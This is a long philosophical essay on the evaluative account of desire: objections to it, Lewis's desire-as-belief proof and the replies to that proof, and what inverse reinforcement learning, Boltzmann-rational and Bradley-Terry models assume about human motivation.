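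The standard might instead come from a shared practice. A chess player who admires his own rook sacrifice is wrong if the move is poor by the criteria players use to criticise one another's games. Judgments about what makes a good friend or a good day's work might likewise be right or wrong by criteria that people learn from those around them. A defender of this standard would have to say which practice counts when several overlap. Mara's firm and her friends may have different ideas of a well-spent evening, and each group might think her mistaken by its own criteria.

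The evaluative account of motivation is compatible with any of these standards, because it concerns what people take to be good when they act. It is even compatible with the view that nothing is good, in which case everyone acts on a mistake. *The Guise of the Good* concludes that no view in metaethics, the study of what moral and evaluative judgments are about, follows directly from the thesis. Non-cognitivists, who deny that such judgments can be true or false in the way ordinary beliefs can, may also accept it if they interpret "seeing as good" in their own terms. A Humean can accept these standards too, as Smith does when he defines normative reasons by what a person would want if she were fully rational.

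The account does seem to exclude the view that what is good for a person is simply whatever she now desires. If desiring something is already seeing it as good, the desire cannot also be what makes it good. This raises some doubt about the standard of full reflection as well. On the evaluative account, a fully informed Mara's desires would also be appearances or judgments of value. If value consisted only in what she would then desire, there would be nothing for them to be right or wrong about. A defender of the evaluative account can avoid this difficulty by treating Mara's informed desires as good evidence of what is valuable, without saying that they make it valuable.

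Some philosophers also limit the kinds of mistake that are possible. An abstract of *On Desiring the Desirable* (Bond, 1981) describes the view that a person who wants something worthless is wrong only about whether it has the desirable features she believes it has, not about whether those features are desirable. All mistakes in desire would then be factual. Mara might still have given prestige too much weight against friendship, but she could not have been wrong to see something good in prestige.

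### Wanting what one thinks bad or worthless

In its basic form, the guise of the good is the thesis that a person sees some good in whatever she desires. Michael Stocker argued in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) that the thesis conflicts with what we know about people. Those who are depressed, or who suffer from the listlessness traditionally called accidie, may judge many things good yet have no inclination to pursue any of them. But these cases are a problem only for philosophers who hold the converse, that a person desires everything she sees as good.

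Perverse desires directly challenge that claim. Augustine wrote that he stole pears as a boy because it was forbidden, with no motive except wickedness itself, and Milton's Satan seems to pursue evil because it is evil. Velleman complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", and wants a theory with room for people who are disaffected, silly, satanic or punk. Anscombe had already answered that Satan does see something good in what he does, namely the freedom of a will that submits to nobody. Velleman replies that this makes Satan a lover of the good, and "a rather sappy Satan". Raz thinks the charge of blandness is misplaced, because the thesis fits Hitler and religious fanatics more straightforwardly than the local grocer.

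Defenders who find Anscombe's description of Satan forced can treat him as an exception. Raz has suggested that perverse agents do not act for reasons at all, but are non-rationally drawn to going against what is valuable. David Sussman counts perversity as a marginal case of acting for reasons, one that undermines the capacity it depends on. Raz's later *The Guise of the Bad* distinguishes doing something for the reason that one believes it to be bad from being motivated by the features that in fact make it bad. The pear thief could be attracted by the risk and defiance of stealing without treating its badness as a reason. Defenders could also restate the thesis as a claim about what is typical, just as "birds lay eggs" is true although many birds never do. Satan would then not refute it, but the thesis would be less useful to anyone who wants to learn from a particular action, since that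 action might be an exception.

Velleman's main argument, which does not depend on Satan, is that a person who desires something does not thereby make a value judgment. He grants that she regards it as "to be brought about", and that philosophers may call this regarding it as good. But a belief aims to get the facts right, whereas a desire, in his view, aims only at its own satisfaction, whether or not satisfying it would be good. Velleman and Railton also argue that the claim that action aims at the good is either false or trivial. It is false if "good" means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, because people plainly pursue other things. It is trivial if "good" means only "whatever we aim at".

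Philip Clark replies that the idea of a good life can have a meaning of its own, independent of what anyone aims at, without amounting to a full theory of what such a life contains. Tenenbaum adds that the evaluative account explains why people can be criticised for acting on bad reasons. On this account, they have missed an aim internal to action, much as someone who believes something on thin evidence has missed an aim internal to belief. A Humean like Smith would answer that reason can set standards for desires without being part of them. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a desire must itself contain the standard by which others criticise it.

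### Acting for a reason one does not think good

Kieran Setiya imagines a father who runs out of a burning house without warning or rescuing his family. The father can say without contradiction that the danger is his reason for fleeing but does not justify it. Setiya concludes that to act for a reason, the father needs to be able to explain what he is doing but does not need to think well of it.

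Setiya backs the example with a general argument. Everyone, including defenders of the guise of the good, accepts that a person can act because of a fact that does not make the action good. So "he is fleeing because of the danger" and "the danger gives him no reason to flee" can both be true, and Setiya sees no reason why the father could not believe both of himself. Tenenbaum answers that two statements can be compatible even if nobody could sensibly believe both about themselves. For example, "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" could be true of me, but I could not sensibly assert it. This shows that Setiya's general argument is incomplete, but it does not show that the father's words are absurd in the same way, and they do not sound absurd.

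Defenders can instead reply that their claim requires only that the agent see some good in what he does. The father may see something good in staying alive while admitting that it doesn't begin to justify leaving his children behind. I think many readers would find this the most natural description of his state of mind, but Setiya stipulates that the father denies the danger is any good reason at all. Bernard Williams had a related doubt. According to Orsi's *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, he thought it takes an "extra step" to get from wanting something to thinking it good. Orsi rejects two types of answer that defenders might give Williams.

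### Wanting without valuing

In a chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017), Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker draw counterexamples from ordinary life. At the start of a long business meeting, you remember a joke. You believe that telling it would be bad in every respect, because it is inappropriate, would offend some of your colleagues, and isn't even slightly funny. You might still have a weak desire to tell it. In another example, Thomas plans to have a break and wants to go to the kitchen to make coffee. He believes that going there is a way to get coffee, but has never considered whether it is good to go. In a third, Pauline, a lover of French cinema, wants to see a new film that could be a masterpiece or a fiasco. She will regard the evening as a terrible waste if the film is bad, so she suspends judgment on whether seeing it would be good.

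The joke is a stronger objection to the belief version than to the appearance version, because telling it could appear attractive to someone who believes there is nothing good about it. Raz would reply to the Thomas case that people have many beliefs they are not thinking about. Döring and Eker anticipate this reply and distinguish a belief Thomas already has from a readiness to form one if asked. Whether this distinction answers Raz depends on how much it takes to have a belief. Pauline's case seems weaker, because she can find something good about seeing the film, such as a fair chance that it is a masterpiece, without settling whether seeing it would be good overall.

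Döring and Eker have a more serious objection to the appearance version. Most desires persist while the person is thinking of something else or is asleep. If a desire is an experience of something as good, it is hard to see how it could persist when the person is having no such experience. It is not enough that she would have the experience if she thought about the matter, since she might have the desire for an hour without thinking about it. A defender could reply that the enduring desire is a readiness for such experiences, but would then have to give up the claim that every desire is itself an appearance of the good. Tenenbaum can accommodate enduring desires more easily, because he explains the link between desire and goodness by what desires aim at, not by what they feel like.

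Döring and Eker also doubt that appearances can show why an action makes sense to the person doing it, which is what philosophers introduced evaluations to do. The person who wants the computer does not accept that buying it would be good, so the appearance gives her no justification from her own point of view. Quinn's man remains just as puzzling if we add a belief or an appearance that turned-on radios are good in themselves. Döring and Eker would distinguish desires from compulsive urges without appealing to value, by how each relates to planning. Someone with a desire is disposed to form long-term intentions about it and fit it into larger plans, whereas someone with an urge plans around it.

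### Animals and small children

A dog can want to play ball and a baby can want to be picked up, though neither seems able to judge that these things are worth having. Velleman notes that children must learn the concept of the desirable, and asks how anyone could teach it to them except by disciplining desires they already have. If he is right, desires come before judgments about what deserves to be desired.

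Raz can accept this, because his thesis is about the intentions of creatures with concepts, and he thinks that other animals act intentionally under quite different conditions. Those who want their account to cover all desires must explain how something can appear good to a creature that has no concept of goodness. Jennifer Hawkins credits infants with "evaluative impressions", experiences in which a response such as grabbing an object seems to them to make sense. Tenenbaum denies that a desire has to represent its object as good. A person can believe that it is raining without also believing that it is true that it is raining, though it would be paradoxical to say "I believe it is raining, but that is false". Similarly, he thinks that a baby can desire something without representing it as good, though it would be paradoxical for an adult to say that she desired to use eye drops but saw nothing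 good about using them.

These replies make the guise of the good easier to apply to infants by weakening its requirements. Velleman would say they weaken them too much, because a state that a baby can have without any idea of worth is not a value judgment. For human adults, at least, defenders can hold that desire starts in this simpler form and becomes answerable to value judgments as people learn to make them. A Humean could describe the same development as desires coming first and children learning to evaluate them later.

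### Weakness of will

If Socrates was right that weakness of will never occurs, someone who seems to act against her own judgment must have changed her mind or never really made that judgment. Kirwin (2023) reports in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* that most later defenders of the guise of the good have claimed only that the person sees some good in what she does. If Mara stays at her desk while judging that an evening with her friends would be better, she is not a counterexample to this weaker claim, because she still sees some good in the promotion.

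On this solution, people need only see some good in what they do, so a choice shows that the person saw some good in the option, but not that she thought it better than the alternatives. Learning how Mara ranks her options requires a comparative claim. Davidson proposed that if a person judges it better to do one thing than another, she wants to do it more. But he also held that people do what they want more when they are free to do either, and that weakness of will occurs. These claims look inconsistent. The first two imply that if Mara judges it better to leave, and is free to leave or stay, she will leave, which seems to rule out weakness of will.

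Davidson resolved the conflict by distinguishing a judgment about what is better given everything the person has considered from an unqualified judgment that one action is better, which he identified with the intention itself. Mara can conclude that going out would be better given everything she has considered, and still make the unqualified judgment in favour of staying. Rationality requires the two judgments to agree, but they may not, much as a juror may grant that the evidence as a whole favours acquittal and still believe that the defendant did it. On this account weakness of will is both possible and irrational, as it seems to be. The account also implies that Mara never acts against her unqualified judgment, but some people who give in to temptation would deny that they made any such judgment in favour of giving in.

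The belief version has more trouble with a smoker who thinks that smoking is bad in every respect, including the pleasure it gives her. If she can smoke intentionally, she does so without believing that anything about it is good. Defenders of the appearance version can say that smoking still appears good to her, as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. They can say the same about Gary Watson's squash player, who feels an urge after losing to smash his racket into his opponent, although on reflection he sees no value in doing so. But an illusion does not usually make people act. Someone who knows that the lines are equal will say so if asked to bet on it, and the appearance theorist has to explain why the smoker doesn't discount the appearance in the same way. Leibniz suggested that the vividness of an evaluative representation can affect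 motivation. Humeans have an easier time, because they don't think the strength of a desire depends on a judgment about value.

Experiments on rats show that pleasure can remain when motivation is lost. To measure pleasure separately from an animal's willingness to work for food, Kent Berridge and his colleagues put liquids directly into rats' mouths and recorded their reactions. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their lips at sugar, and gape at bitter quinine, much as human babies do. The researchers call the positive reactions "liking" and the motivation to obtain a reward "wanting", with quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. In experiments reported in 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy almost all the dopamine-releasing neurons in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they reacted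 to the taste of sugar as positively as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this work in support of Schroeder's view that pleasure is only an effect of the dopamine system.

Cindy Wyvell and Berridge produced the opposite separation in 2000. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and, in separate sessions, taught them that a signal meant free sugar. They then injected amphetamine, which increases the effect of dopamine, into a brain region called the nucleus accumbens, and tested the rats when no pellets were available. The signal set off much more lever-pressing with the drug than without it. But in taste tests, the drug did not make the rats react more positively to sugar.

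The two experiments count against any theory on which wanting something more always means enjoying it more. They do not test the evaluative account, because being good is not the same as being pleasant, and a rat's facial reaction is not a judgment about whether sugar is worth having. Berridge and Robinson have proposed that a similar process occurs in human addiction, where drugs make the "wanting" system more sensitive and people come to crave what they no longer much enjoy. If they are right, addicts' choices will often be a poor guide to their pleasure. To learn whether those choices also go against the addicts' judgment of what is worth doing, researchers would have to find out what addicts judge at the moment they give in. Even someone who judged the drug worthless at that moment might crave it because it still appeared good to her, as Stampe would say, or because she had a strong desire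 that involved no evaluation, as a Humean would say.

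## Can a belief about what is good do the work of a utility function?

Decision theory explains action using probabilities, which represent what a person believes, and utilities, which represent what she wants. This division suits the Humean account. On the evaluative account, a belief about what is good might replace the utility, though the philosopher David Lewis argued that it cannot.

*Desire as belief* (Lewis, 1999; first published in 1988) begins with a department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is quite the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that appointing Meane would be good, all things considered. You seem to have acted on a belief and against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, like your desire to have Neiss as a colleague, and others are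 cold, like your desire to hire the best candidate, and that Humeans never claimed that only warm desires move people. An opponent could answer that the cold desire is just the belief itself, so Lewis states this view as an equation and tries to derive a contradiction from it.

### The thesis as an equation

In the sequel, Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, reads Hume as holding that our actions "serve our values according to our credences". A credence is a degree of belief, which decision theorists represent by a probability P. They represent the strength of a person's desire that a proposition A be true by a number V(A). Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, in which V(A) is an average over the ways in which A could come true, each weighted by its probability given A:

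V(A) = Σ P(w | A) · u(w)

Here *w* stands for a complete possible outcome and u(*w*) for its utility. If Mara thinks an evening with her friends is equally likely to be delightful (utility 10) or dull (utility 2), then V for the evening is 6.

Lewis's desire-as-belief thesis is that for every proposition A there is a proposition Å (pronounced "A-halo"), to the effect that A is good, such that in every rational state of mind

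V(A) = P(Å)

If Mara is 70 per cent sure that seeing her friends would be good, the strength of her desire to see them is 0.7. This version measures desires from 0 to 1, like probabilities, and treats goodness as all or nothing. Lewis extended his argument to degrees of goodness. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) adds that replacing the equation with near-equality or proportionality would not help, because the two sides can differ widely.

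The thesis is only about rational people. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, note that ordinary experience of confused desires would otherwise refute it without any mathematics. They also argue that some Humeans could accept it, since Michael Smith, for example, allows that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs. Å could also be the proposition that A would satisfy the person's own considered desires, rather than a proposition about objective goodness, and Lewis's argument would threaten that version too. So if the argument works, others besides evaluative theorists have to respond to it.

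### The contradiction

Let A be the proposition that Mara spends this evening with her friends, and Å the proposition that it would be good if she did.

1. Suppose Mara learns that A is true. V(A) does not change, because it was already an average over the ways in which A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A. This premise is known as invariance.
2. The thesis has to hold both before and after she learns A. Before, V(A) = P(Å). Afterwards, V(A) must equal her new probability for Å, which by the standard Bayesian rule for updating is P(Å | A).
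3. Since V(A) is the same both times, P(Å | A) = P(Å). In other words, A and Å are probabilistically independent, so learning that she will go out tells Mara nothing about whether going out would be good.
4. The thesis covers every rational state of mind, so this independence must survive anything she might learn. It does not survive her learning "A or Å", that at least one of the two propositions is true.

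Suppose Mara gives A and Å a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 1/4. Learning "A or Å" rules out one of them.

| Possibility | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
| She goes out, and going out would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She goes out, and going out would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She stays at her desk, and going out would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
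| She stays at her desk, and going out would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability of Å has risen to 2/3, but the probability of Å given A is still 1/2, since the first two rows remain equally likely. Å and A are no longer independent, so the thesis cannot hold in her new state of mind. The news left the possibilities in which she goes out equally likely, so V(A), the strength of her desire to go out, is still 1/2 even though she now believes more strongly that going out would be good.

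Other starting numbers give the same result, provided that A and Å both have nonzero probability and "A or Å" is not certain. A defender could exclude these cases only by making the thesis nearly empty. Horacio Arló-Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi reached a further negative result, stated in the title of their 1995 paper, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*.

It is hard to think of an ordinary way to learn "A or Å" and nothing else. Robert Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, thinks the natural way to resist the proof is to question whether anyone could. The Bayesian rule specifies how to respond to evidence, but does not imply that every proposition could be someone's total evidence. Williams also doubts that a person can always learn a purely factual proposition without changing any of her views about what is good. Someone who defends the equation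 this way must explain what people can learn.

### Expected goodness in place of belief

The most useful reply for modelling gives up the equation between desiring A and believing that A is good. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires things to an extent equal to their expected goodness. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*, then

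V(A) = Σ i · P(Gᵢ | A)

This follows from Jeffrey's formula if the utility of each complete outcome is how good that outcome is. With only two levels of goodness, 1 and 0, the sum reduces to the probability that the world is good given A. The equation also avoids the contradiction. A already implies "A or Å", so learning "A or Å" cannot change this probability, and both sides of the equation stay the same.

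Beliefs about what is good must allow for degrees of goodness in any case. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), a draft of Bradley and Stefánsson's paper, describes two friends, Ann and Bob, falling overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob. You also find saving both about twice as desirable as saving only one. On the simple thesis, your probability that saving both would be good would have to be close to 2, which is impossible. To keep these desires, you could be no more than 50 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, the limit for each would be one in six. If desire instead follows expected goodness, you can be certain that each rescue would be good and still think that two would be better.

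Williams points out a limitation of Broome's proposal. It gives a motivational role to beliefs about how good complete outcomes are, but one might have wanted to know how a belief such as "giving this money to charity is good" motivates people. Broome also thinks that Humeans can accept his formula, because they disagree with their opponents only about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. So the formula is compatible with the evaluative account but gives no reason to prefer it to the Humean one.

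Lewis considered a related view, on which V(A) is the probability, given A, that something objectively good happens. He called it Desire by Necessity and did not try to refute it. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, takes his complaint to be that the view requires rational people with the same starting beliefs and the same evidence to want the same things. Lewis was looking for a form of anti-Humeanism that allowed them to differ. Many defenders of the evaluative account would not mind ruling out such differences, since they think that when two people disagree about what is worthwhile, at least one of them is mistaken.

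Ruth Weintraub argued that no sensible anti-Humean would accept Lewis's equation. Campbell thinks that replies like hers and Broome's may reassure anti-Humeans but don't address the wider threat that some philosophers saw in Lewis's proof to the view that there are facts about value. His own reply is that the proof begs the question. He argues that if desire as belief is true, a person's credence in Å must always equal her credence that something good happens given A. That credence is already conditional on A, so learning A cannot change it. But then Å does not behave like an ordinary proposition. In the table, Å is true in two of the four possibilities, and ordinary updating raises its probability to 2/3, whereas on Campbell's view it would have to stay at 1/2. Lewis had argued in earlier work on conditionals that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability in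 the way Campbell requires. Campbell answers that those results are disputed, and that relying on them would give Lewis a different argument from the one he used.

### Causal decision theory

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that an anti-Humean could adopt causal decision theory. Jeffrey's formula weights outcomes by how likely they are given that A is true, so it treats A as evidence about the rest of the world. Causal decision theorists weight outcomes by how likely they would be if the person brought A about. The two weightings differ in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected you to leave a second, smaller prize. Taking both prizes is evidence that the closed box is empty, but does not cause it to be empty.

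The causal value of taking both prizes depends on how likely you now think it is that the box is full. If you learned that you would take both, you would conclude that the box is almost certainly empty, and the value would fall. So invariance fails for causal value, and so does the first step of the proof. Lewis accepted causal decision theory for choosing actions, but he thought Jeffrey's formula was the right measure of how desirable a state of affairs is. Byrne and Hájek reject this separation, so for them a person's desire to do something must match her reasons for choosing it.

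Williams argues that this does little to help the anti-Humean. In one common version of causal decision theory, a person divides her credence among hypotheses about what depends causally on what. If she is certain which hypothesis is true, the probability of an outcome if she brought A about is its probability given A. The two theories then agree about her, and Lewis's proof still applies. Williams makes a similar argument about a version that relies on objective chances. A thesis about all rational people has to cover those who know the causal facts or the chances, so it fails on both versions.

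One version escapes by reading Å as a conditional such as "if A were true, things would be good", which makes the equation consistent. But Williams thinks it gives terrible advice. In his example, the devil invites you to toss a coin many times. If every toss lands heads, you go to hell, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you decline to play, you get one sweet. On some theories of conditionals, you can be certain that the coin would not land heads every time, even though you know there is a small chance that it would. This version then gives hell no weight and implies that you should play. A defender could reject those theories, but Williams expects similar trouble whenever the probabilities used for decisions depart from known chances.

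Byrne and Hájek mention two other replies to the proof, that it applies only to hyper-idealised agents and that decision theory cannot express anti-Humeanism at all. Someone who accepts the second reply gets no help from decision theory in turning the evaluative account into a choice model.

### Goodness that depends on the judge

Hájek and Pettit keep the equation but reject the proof's assumption that Å is the same proposition before and after Mara learns something. If "it is good that I go out" means something like "I approve of going out", the proposition it expresses depends on her state of mind. After she learns "A or Å", the same words can express a different proposition, with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3, and the equation holds again.

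Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it "too easy". For almost any strength of desire, some proposition has a matching probability, but the match does not make that proposition the proposition that A is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories of value independently imply that "good" or "right" varies with the speaker in this way. They mention expressivism, on which calling something good expresses approval of it, and theories on which the right action is the one that maximises expected goodness according to the agent.

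The approval version fits Mara's story poorly. When she says that she was wrong about prestige, she means to reject her old judgment. If that judgment was about what she approved of then, and her new one is about what she approves of now, both can be true, and she has corrected nothing. Hájek and Pettit accept this difficulty, but reply that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in approval is a sign that somebody's attitude was badly formed, and so is worth discussing. Their theory of right action fares better, because an agent's expectations of goodness can be badly informed even if goodness itself does not vary between people.

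### Keeping facts and values apart

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that desire as belief and invariance can both hold if one separates factual from evaluative propositions. They describe each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state, and suppose that its probability is the product of theirs. They then apply the thesis only to factual propositions, and let people update only on factual evidence. If Å is purely evaluative, it is independent of A and remains so after updating. "A or Å" mixes the two kinds of proposition, so it is no longer admissible evidence.

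This consistency comes at a high price for anyone who wants to model people as learning what is worthwhile. If facts and values are independent in this way, no purely factual evidence can change a person's beliefs about value. Mara could hear from everyone who ever held the post, and watch how they lived, without having any reason to change her mind about prestige. Bradley and List do not claim that the separation is always possible. They conclude that nobody should accept all three of the following claims:

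- The desire for A always equals the belief that A is good.
- Learning that A is true never changes the desire for it.
- A and the proposition that A is good are sometimes correlated.

Humeans can drop the first claim. Those who equate desire with belief must drop either the second or the third.

Bradley and Stefánsson drop the second, invariance. They argue that V in Jeffrey's theory measures how welcome the news of A would be, and that news one already expects is hardly welcome. Suppose Mara values getting the promotion 20 units more than missing it, and that learning nothing has a value of 0. If her chances are even, getting it is worth +10 and missing it −10. If her chances rise to 90 per cent, getting it is worth only +2 and missing it −18, because the probability-weighted average must still be 0. As she becomes certain of the promotion, its news value falls to zero.

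The gap between getting the promotion and missing it stays at 20, and only the zero point moves. The Boltzmann-rational model depends only on differences between options, so subtracting the same amount from all of them leaves its predictions unchanged. A researcher can instead keep the utilities of complete outcomes fixed, as Williams does in restating the proof, and invariance then follows from Jeffrey's formula. Stefánsson's earlier paper, *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, acknowledges that Jeffrey himself accepted a thesis that implies invariance. Rejecting invariance also complicates Broome's formula. If the numbers in V shift as Mara learns, the degrees of goodness must shift with them, and Bradley and Stefánsson accept that "the world is good to degree 4" will be true of different worlds after she learns something.

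### One utility function at a time

Lewis's proof depends on what happens when people learn. As Williams notes, it does not show that the equation must fail within a single state of mind. An IRL researcher who observes someone while their views stay the same can therefore describe that person with either a utility function or beliefs about what is good.

Suppose Mara thinks that an evening spent working for prestige is worth 4 with probability *p*, and otherwise worth 0. She is sure that an evening with her friends is worth 2. By Broome's formula, working late has a value of 4*p*, so it exceeds an evening with friends by 4*p* − 2. In the Boltzmann-rational model with two options, the probability that she works late is

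P(late) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(4p − 2)))

If *p* is 0.85, the expected difference is 3.4 − 2 = 1.4, and with β = 1 she works late about 80 per cent of the time. If *p* is 0.15, the difference is −1.4, and she works late about 20 per cent of the time. These are the proportions in Mara's two periods.

A Humean can describe Mara in the first period without any uncertainty about value, by assigning a utility of 3.4 to working late and 2 to seeing friends. The prediction would also be the same if Mara thought prestige had an even chance of being worth 6.8 or nothing, since the expected value is still 3.4. For the second period, the Humean lowers the utility of working late to 0.6 and keeps seeing friends at 2. In each period, an ordinary utility function describes her as well as a belief about value does.

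For a single pair of options, such a match is easy to find, since some difference in utility will fit any proportion between 0 and 1. For one utility function to match all the choices Mara might face at a given time, several conditions have to hold:

- She can compare what an evening is worth on one hypothesis about value with what it is worth on another, so that 4, 2 and 0 belong to one scale.
- Her uncertainty about value affects her choices only through the expected value. She does not, for instance, avoid prestige just because its worth is in doubt.
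- *p* stays the same over the period, and is the same whichever option she takes.
- No option would let her find out more about what prestige is worth before she commits herself.
- Both models use the same β and the same beliefs about ordinary facts.

The two descriptions differ in whether they let a researcher predict how Mara will respond to evidence about value. In the first period, her odds that prestige is worth 4 are 17 to 3. To reverse them, she needs evidence about 32 times as likely if prestige is worth nothing as if it is worth 4. Evidence a little under six times as likely would lower *p* to 1/2, and she would then divide her evenings equally. A researcher who knew what evidence she had received, and how she interpreted it, could predict these changes before seeing her next choice. A utility of 3.4 for working late contains no probability that the evidence could change. If the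 odds were reversed, the researcher would have to replace 3.4 with 0.6 and, without a further account of how desires change, would know to do so only after Mara's behaviour had changed.

But a Humean can also use the model with *p* in it. Suppose Mara wants, for its own sake, to spend her evenings on whatever is most worthwhile. "An evening working for prestige that is worth 4" and "an evening working for prestige that is worth nothing" are then different outcomes, with fixed utilities of 4 and 0, and *p* is her degree of belief that the first is on offer. Lewis defended invariance by describing outcomes this way, with a hypothesis about what is good built into each. He remarked that if pain were the only good, and everyone were about to suffer for ever, he would have to call that outcome good, however sure he was that pain is not good. A Humean who describes Mara like this makes the same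 predictions as a defender of the evaluative account, whatever evidence arrives. The model with *p* conflicts only with the description on which she wanted prestige for its own sake, with a strength of 3.4, and had no further desire to which evidence about its worth was relevant.

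## What inverse reinforcement learning and Boltzmann models assume about motivation

Most IRL models give each state or action a fixed number, like the 3.4 for Mara's late evenings, that doesn't depend on anything like the probability *p*. This makes them look like models of someone who wants things for their own sake and cannot learn what is worth wanting. The resemblance comes partly from the mathematics and partly from how researchers usually interpret it.

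### From optimal behaviour to probable behaviour

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) credit it with formally introducing the IRL problem. Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions would make a given policy optimal. There are always several, including the one that gives every state a reward of zero, so they favoured rewards on which the observed policy beats the next best by a wide margin. They meant IRL to be used for learning a skill from an expert and for finding out what reward a "natural system" is optimising. Researchers have since used it to study animals, without having to suppose that an animal judges anything to be good.

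The expert's motives hardly matter when the goal is to learn a skill. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". On this description, a reward function for driving defines good driving, whatever drivers want. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This works if the reward is a weighted sum of observable features, such as speed and distance from other cars. A learner who matches the expert's average on every feature then earns the same total reward as the expert, whatever the weights are.

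Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single best answer with a probability distribution over reward functions:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) · P(R)

Suppose a researcher gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that Mara's reward leads her to work late 80 per cent of the time and that it leads her to do so 50 per cent of the time. Mara then works late on eight of the first ten evenings. That result is about 6.9 times as likely under the first hypothesis, so the probability of that hypothesis rises from 50 to 87 per cent. This figure measures the researcher's uncertainty about Mara's reward, and Mara may have no doubts herself. The basic Bayesian method leaves out Mara's own uncertainty about what prestige is worth, which *p* represented in the model of her evenings.

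The Bayesian method needs a choice model that gives worse options some probability. If the model assumed that Mara always took the best option, a single evening with her friends would rule out every reward function on which working late is better. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues derived a model that allows for worse choices from the principle that an observer should assume the highest-entropy distribution that matches the data. This distribution is the most spread out, so it adds the least to what the data show. For example, if a driver's trips average 70 per cent motorway, many probability distributions over routes would give this average, and the observer should assume the one with the highest entropy. That distribution gives each route a probability proportional to exp(θ · f), where *f* lists the route's features and θ lists the weights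 that make the averages match. The derivation uses the weights only to match the averages, and researchers then interpret them as the driver's reward.

A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles random outcomes by letting each choice depend only on what has already happened. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

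In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually model a rater's choice between two outputs, A and B, with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with two options and β set to 1. Training adjusts the reward function to make the raters' actual answers as probable as possible, and a second stage trains the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly.

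Researchers also apply the same rule to chatbots' behaviour. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fits it to language models' answers about what a speaker would tell someone who had baked a disappointing cake. The utility of each remark is a weighted sum of how informative it is, how kind it is, and what it conveys about the speaker's own priorities, so the model represents a conflict between honesty and kindness as a difference in weights.

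### Random utility

The Boltzmann rule also follows from a model in which the person always picks the best option. On each occasion, let option *a* have a momentary utility

U(a) = R(a) + ε(a)

and suppose that the person takes whichever option has the highest momentary utility. The terms ε(a) are independent random draws from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below *x* is exp(−exp(−βx)). Its curve has a single peak and a longer tail on the right, and its standard deviation is about 1.28/β. The derivation has three steps.

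1. Option *a* wins with a momentary utility of *x* if ε(a) equals x − R(a) and every other option *b* falls below *x*. The probability that *b* does so is exp(−exp(−β(x − R(b)))).
2. Multiplying the density for *a* by these probabilities gives β · exp(βR(a)) · exp(−βx) · exp(−S · exp(−βx)), where S is the sum of exp(βR(b)) over all the options, including *a*.
3. Adding up over every value of *x* (an integral that becomes simple if t = exp(−βx)) gives exp(βR(a)) · 1/S.

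Therefore

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b))

which is the Boltzmann rule.

The derivation leaves open what ε is. It might be a shift in desire. Mara is lonelier on some days than on others, and each evening she does what she wants most that evening. R would then be the average strength of her desires. Or ε might be an error of evaluation, in which case R would be what each evening is worth and U would be her estimate of it when she chooses, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It might also be the observer's ignorance. Mara may go out whenever one of her friends has a birthday, so someone who knew the dates could predict every choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention another derivation, in which people save energy by not fully investigating which option is best.

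When Mara goes out even though R is higher for working late, she may have done what she wanted, misjudged the evening, or acted on something missing from the researcher's data. The formula gives her choice the same probability in each case.

Even if ε stands for errors of evaluation, it covers only errors that come and go. Let R\* be the true value of an option, supposing there is such a thing, and let R̂ be the value that a person assigns to it when she chooses. If Mara overrates late work by 2 every evening, then for that option

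R̂ = R\* + 2 + ε

A researcher who fits the Boltzmann rule to her choices will recover R\* + 2 as the reward of working late, up to scale and zero point, so the inferred reward function will include her lasting error.

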